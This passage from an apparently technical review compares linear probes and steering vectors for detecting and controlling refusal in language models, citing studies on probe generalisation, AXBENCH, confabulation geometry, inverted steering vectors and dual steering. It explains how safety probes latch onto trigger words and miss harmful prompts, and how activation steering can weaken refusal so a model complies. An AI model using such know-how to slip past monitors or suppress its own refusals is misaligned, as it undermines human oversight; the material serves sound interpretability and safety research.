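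In all these cases a new threshold can restore the intended rate of false alarms, but it can't repair a probe that no longer ranks requests well. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe requests deliberately contain alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process. The base-model probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest, but only 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench, which contains other harmless requests that sound dangerous. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

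This is partly because the probes respond to wording. A classifier given only the text reached an AUC of 0.64 on OR-Bench, close to the weakest probe's 0.67. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports that the probes in an earlier paper, *False Sense of Security* (2025), scored above 98% on familiar data but had learned trigger words and patterns of instruction, and failed to generalise. A different offset would not have helped, because the direction was wrong for the new prompts.

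David and Fomin tried to improve the ranking by adding a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to classify the input, and reading the activation at the end of that instruction. They tested each probe on datasets it hadn't seen. When the instruction named the classes "malicious" and "benign", the average AUC rose by 3.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 3.2 in Gemma 4 12B. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked almost as well, adding 3.6 and 2.7 points.

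But naming the real classes in the instruction caught more attacks at a threshold that flagged only 1% of benign prompts. David and Fomin caution that results at one strict threshold are noisy. Two instructions with similar AUCs can still differ in usefulness, because a strict threshold depends on the highest-scoring benign prompts, while the AUC averages over all of them.

### The best direction for reading

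So far the direction has been fixed. A detector may work better with a different one, because the difference in means isn't always the direction that best separates two groups.

Suppose both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, and that a share p of requests is harmful. Comparing the two probability densities at an activation v gives the log-odds that the request is harmful:

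w · (v − (m₊ + m₋)/2) + log [p / (1 − p)]

w = Σ⁻¹(m₊ − m₋) = Σ⁻¹r

The log-odds that a request is harmful are an affine function of v. If harmful and harmless requests are equally common, the boundary passes through the midpoint between the means. If only 1% of requests are harmful, the log-odds are 4.6 lower for every activation. The right constant for a detector therefore depends on how common the behaviour is, unlike the reference point for steering.

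The matrix Σ⁻¹ changes the direction when coordinates are correlated or vary by different amounts. In the earlier example of concept erasure, activations with the concept were (1, 5) and (−1, 3), and those without it were (1, 3) and (−1, 1). The difference in means, r = (0, 2), uses only the second coordinate. One activation from each group has a 3 there, so these two tie, and the AUC is 0.875 if a tie counts as half.

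The first coordinate accounts for all the variation within each group. Subtracting it from the second gives 4 for both activations with the concept and 2 for both without it, which is perfect separation. The formula finds this. Using the covariance of all the activations together, which gives the same direction as the covariance within groups,

w = Σ⁻¹r = (−2, 2)

The probe and the difference in means are 45° apart. The probe weights also determine how far LEACE moves an activation.

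r is the better vector for steering here. Adding it to (1, 3) gives (1, 5), which is an ordinary activation with the concept. Adding w instead gives (−1, 5), where the second coordinate exceeds the first by 6, more than in any ordinary activation. The negative weight in w cancels irrelevant variation when w is used for reading, but adding w also makes an unwanted change to the first coordinate.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found such a difference in a real model. A small model that can't answer a factual question may say so, which the study counts as a refusal, or make something up. Kazei compared 147 refusals with 402 wrong answers, using activations from the final layer of Qwen3 1.7B just before the reply. The probe and the difference in means had a cosine of 0.46, or an angle of about 63°.

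The difference in means lay almost entirely in the plane of the two directions along which activations varied most. It mixed the tendency to refuse with the question's topic, especially whether it concerned current events. The probe gave less weight to that plane, roughly matched Σ⁻¹r, and had an AUC of 0.944. Kazei didn't test whether these directions also control refusals of harmful requests.

### Good detectors, poor controls

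Performance on detection and steering can differ much more widely. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested both on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It measured detection by the AUC on texts with and without the concept. For steering, a judge model rated how well each answer expressed the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The overall steering score runs from 0 to 2 and is low if any of the three ratings is low.

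| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature chosen by AUC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference in means had the highest detection AUC, although its lead over the probe and the jointly trained vector was not statistically significant. In steering, it scored more than twice as high as the probe, but prompting scored almost four times as high as the difference in means. Choosing autoencoder features by their AUC made detection much better and steering slightly worse.

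A shortage of training data may explain why the probe didn't show the clear advantage in detection that the formula above seems to predict. Wu and colleagues used 144 training examples per concept, far too few to estimate all the correlations between thousands of coordinates. Their probe also had no constant term. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the AUC, but leaving the term out during training can change the weights.

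These results aren't evidence against affine concept editing (ACE), because the table only covers steering by activation addition. Also, many of the concepts were particular words or topics, which are easy to request in a prompt. Refusal is different because developers often train models to resist instructions not to refuse.

Kazei's results show the same gap for a single behaviour. One sparse autoencoder feature alone had an AUC of 0.895, lower than the probe's 0.944. Kazei pushed the activation along each direction by 30% of the activation's usual length and checked whether the model would now start a wrong answer with a typical refusal word. It did so on 35% of questions with the probe's direction, 91% with the feature's, and all of them with a third direction optimised to produce such words.

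Getting the model to produce the first word of a refusal wasn't enough to make it refuse. Even when stronger pushes along the probe direction changed nearly every opening, only 30% of the answers were refusals. The model often began with "As of 2024" and then made up an answer. Forcing it to start with "As", without changing the activations, led to refusals 37% of the time.

### Vectors that detect a behaviour and suppress it

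A vector that detects a behaviour well can weaken that behaviour when used for steering. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied the outputs of individual attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B for five concepts: refusal, truthfulness, willingness to accept correction, wealth-seeking and a preference for short-term rewards. For every model and concept, they found heads in which the difference in means separated examples well but adding it weakened the behaviour. One such vector, for wealth-seeking in Qwen, had an AUC of 0.97.

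Earlier studies of contrastive activation addition found that steering shifted behaviour the wrong way on some inputs, mostly with vectors that separated the two groups poorly. The vectors here separate the groups well, yet their average effect across inputs is reversed.

A score can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones even if increasing it makes the model less likely to refuse. Suppose two heads produce scores a and b, both 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and the model refuses when 2a − b exceeds 0.5. The total is 1 for harmful requests, which the model refuses, and 0 for harmless ones, which it answers. The score b separates the two groups perfectly, but adding 1 to it for a harmful request lowers the total from 1 to 0, and the model complies.

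No offset can correct this. ACE would have the same problem, since raising b also weakens refusal. Torop and colleagues left affine steering for future work.

Torop and colleagues found a way to predict the reversal without generating text. They steered one head and measured how the scores changed in later heads that also separated the concept well. Adding an ordinary steering vector raised those scores on average, and adding an inverted one lowered them. The sign of the average change classified 82% of 90 selected vectors correctly. They regard the test as a diagnostic that doesn't explain why the vectors are inverted.

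Torop and colleagues then used it to improve inference-time intervention, a method that steers many attention heads at once. It picks the heads with the highest AUC and pushes them all towards the behaviour, so it can push some of them the wrong way. Reversing the push in heads with a negative average change gave better results in 27 of 30 experiments, which covered strengthening and weakening each of the five concepts in each model. The gains ranged from 0.9% to 138%, and all three failures were in Qwen. Because they studied only attention heads, it is unclear how common inverted vectors are in the residual stream, which is the focus of most refusal research.

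### Turning a probe into an intervention

A probe's weights and a steering vector are different kinds of object, so using one as the other requires a conversion. In the example with correlated coordinates, multiplying the probe w = (−2, 2) by the covariance matrix Σ recovers the difference in means, (0, 2). This conversion is based on how activations vary in the data. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) propose another, dual steering, based on how activations affect the model's output.

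Their method applies to the final activation λ, which the model turns into probabilities using each token's unembedding γ(y). They describe the same state by a second vector, the average unembedding weighted by those probabilities:

φ(λ) = Σ_y P(y | λ) γ(y)

Ordinary steering with a probe adds its weights w to λ. Dual steering adds them to φ(λ) instead and then finds the activation that corresponds to the result. In practice this takes many small steps. Each step Δλ solves

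C(λ) Δλ = ε w

where ε is a small number and C(λ) is the covariance of the unembeddings under the model's current probabilities. If C(λ) has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, a probe with weights (1, 1) produces a step proportional to (0.25, 1). The activation moves less along the first coordinate because a small change there has a larger effect on the output. The matrix changes as the probabilities change, so the overall edit is neither linear nor affine.

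Park and colleagues prove that, of all activations with a chosen probe score, this path leads to the one that changes the model's output probabilities least, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution to the new one. Under further assumptions about the probe and the concept, the path also changes unrelated concepts least. For example, if the model is about to complete "He is my" with "father", an ideal edit for gender moves that probability to "mother" without making "friend" more likely.

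The probe's constant b doesn't affect the path, but it determines where to stop. The probe's probability for the concept reaches 90% when w · λ is about 2.2 − b. Like ACE, the method can therefore be used to reach a chosen level of the concept instead of shifting by a fixed amount.

In tests on Gemma 3 4B and an image–text model, both kinds of steering produced the target concept, such as French instead of English. Dual steering generally disturbed the other probabilities less. Adding the vector directly sometimes worked well too, especially when the vector was a difference in mean activations, as one would expect if that difference is already a steering vector and needs no conversion.

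When the model is nearly certain of the next token, C(λ) is close to singular and the step is poorly defined, so Park and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to C(λ). Their experiments cover only the last layer and simple changes of word or image, which is a larger obstacle for refusal. Researchers usually steer refusal in the middle layers. An activation there passes through many more components before it affects the output, so the covariance of the unembeddings no longer describes the effect of a small change.
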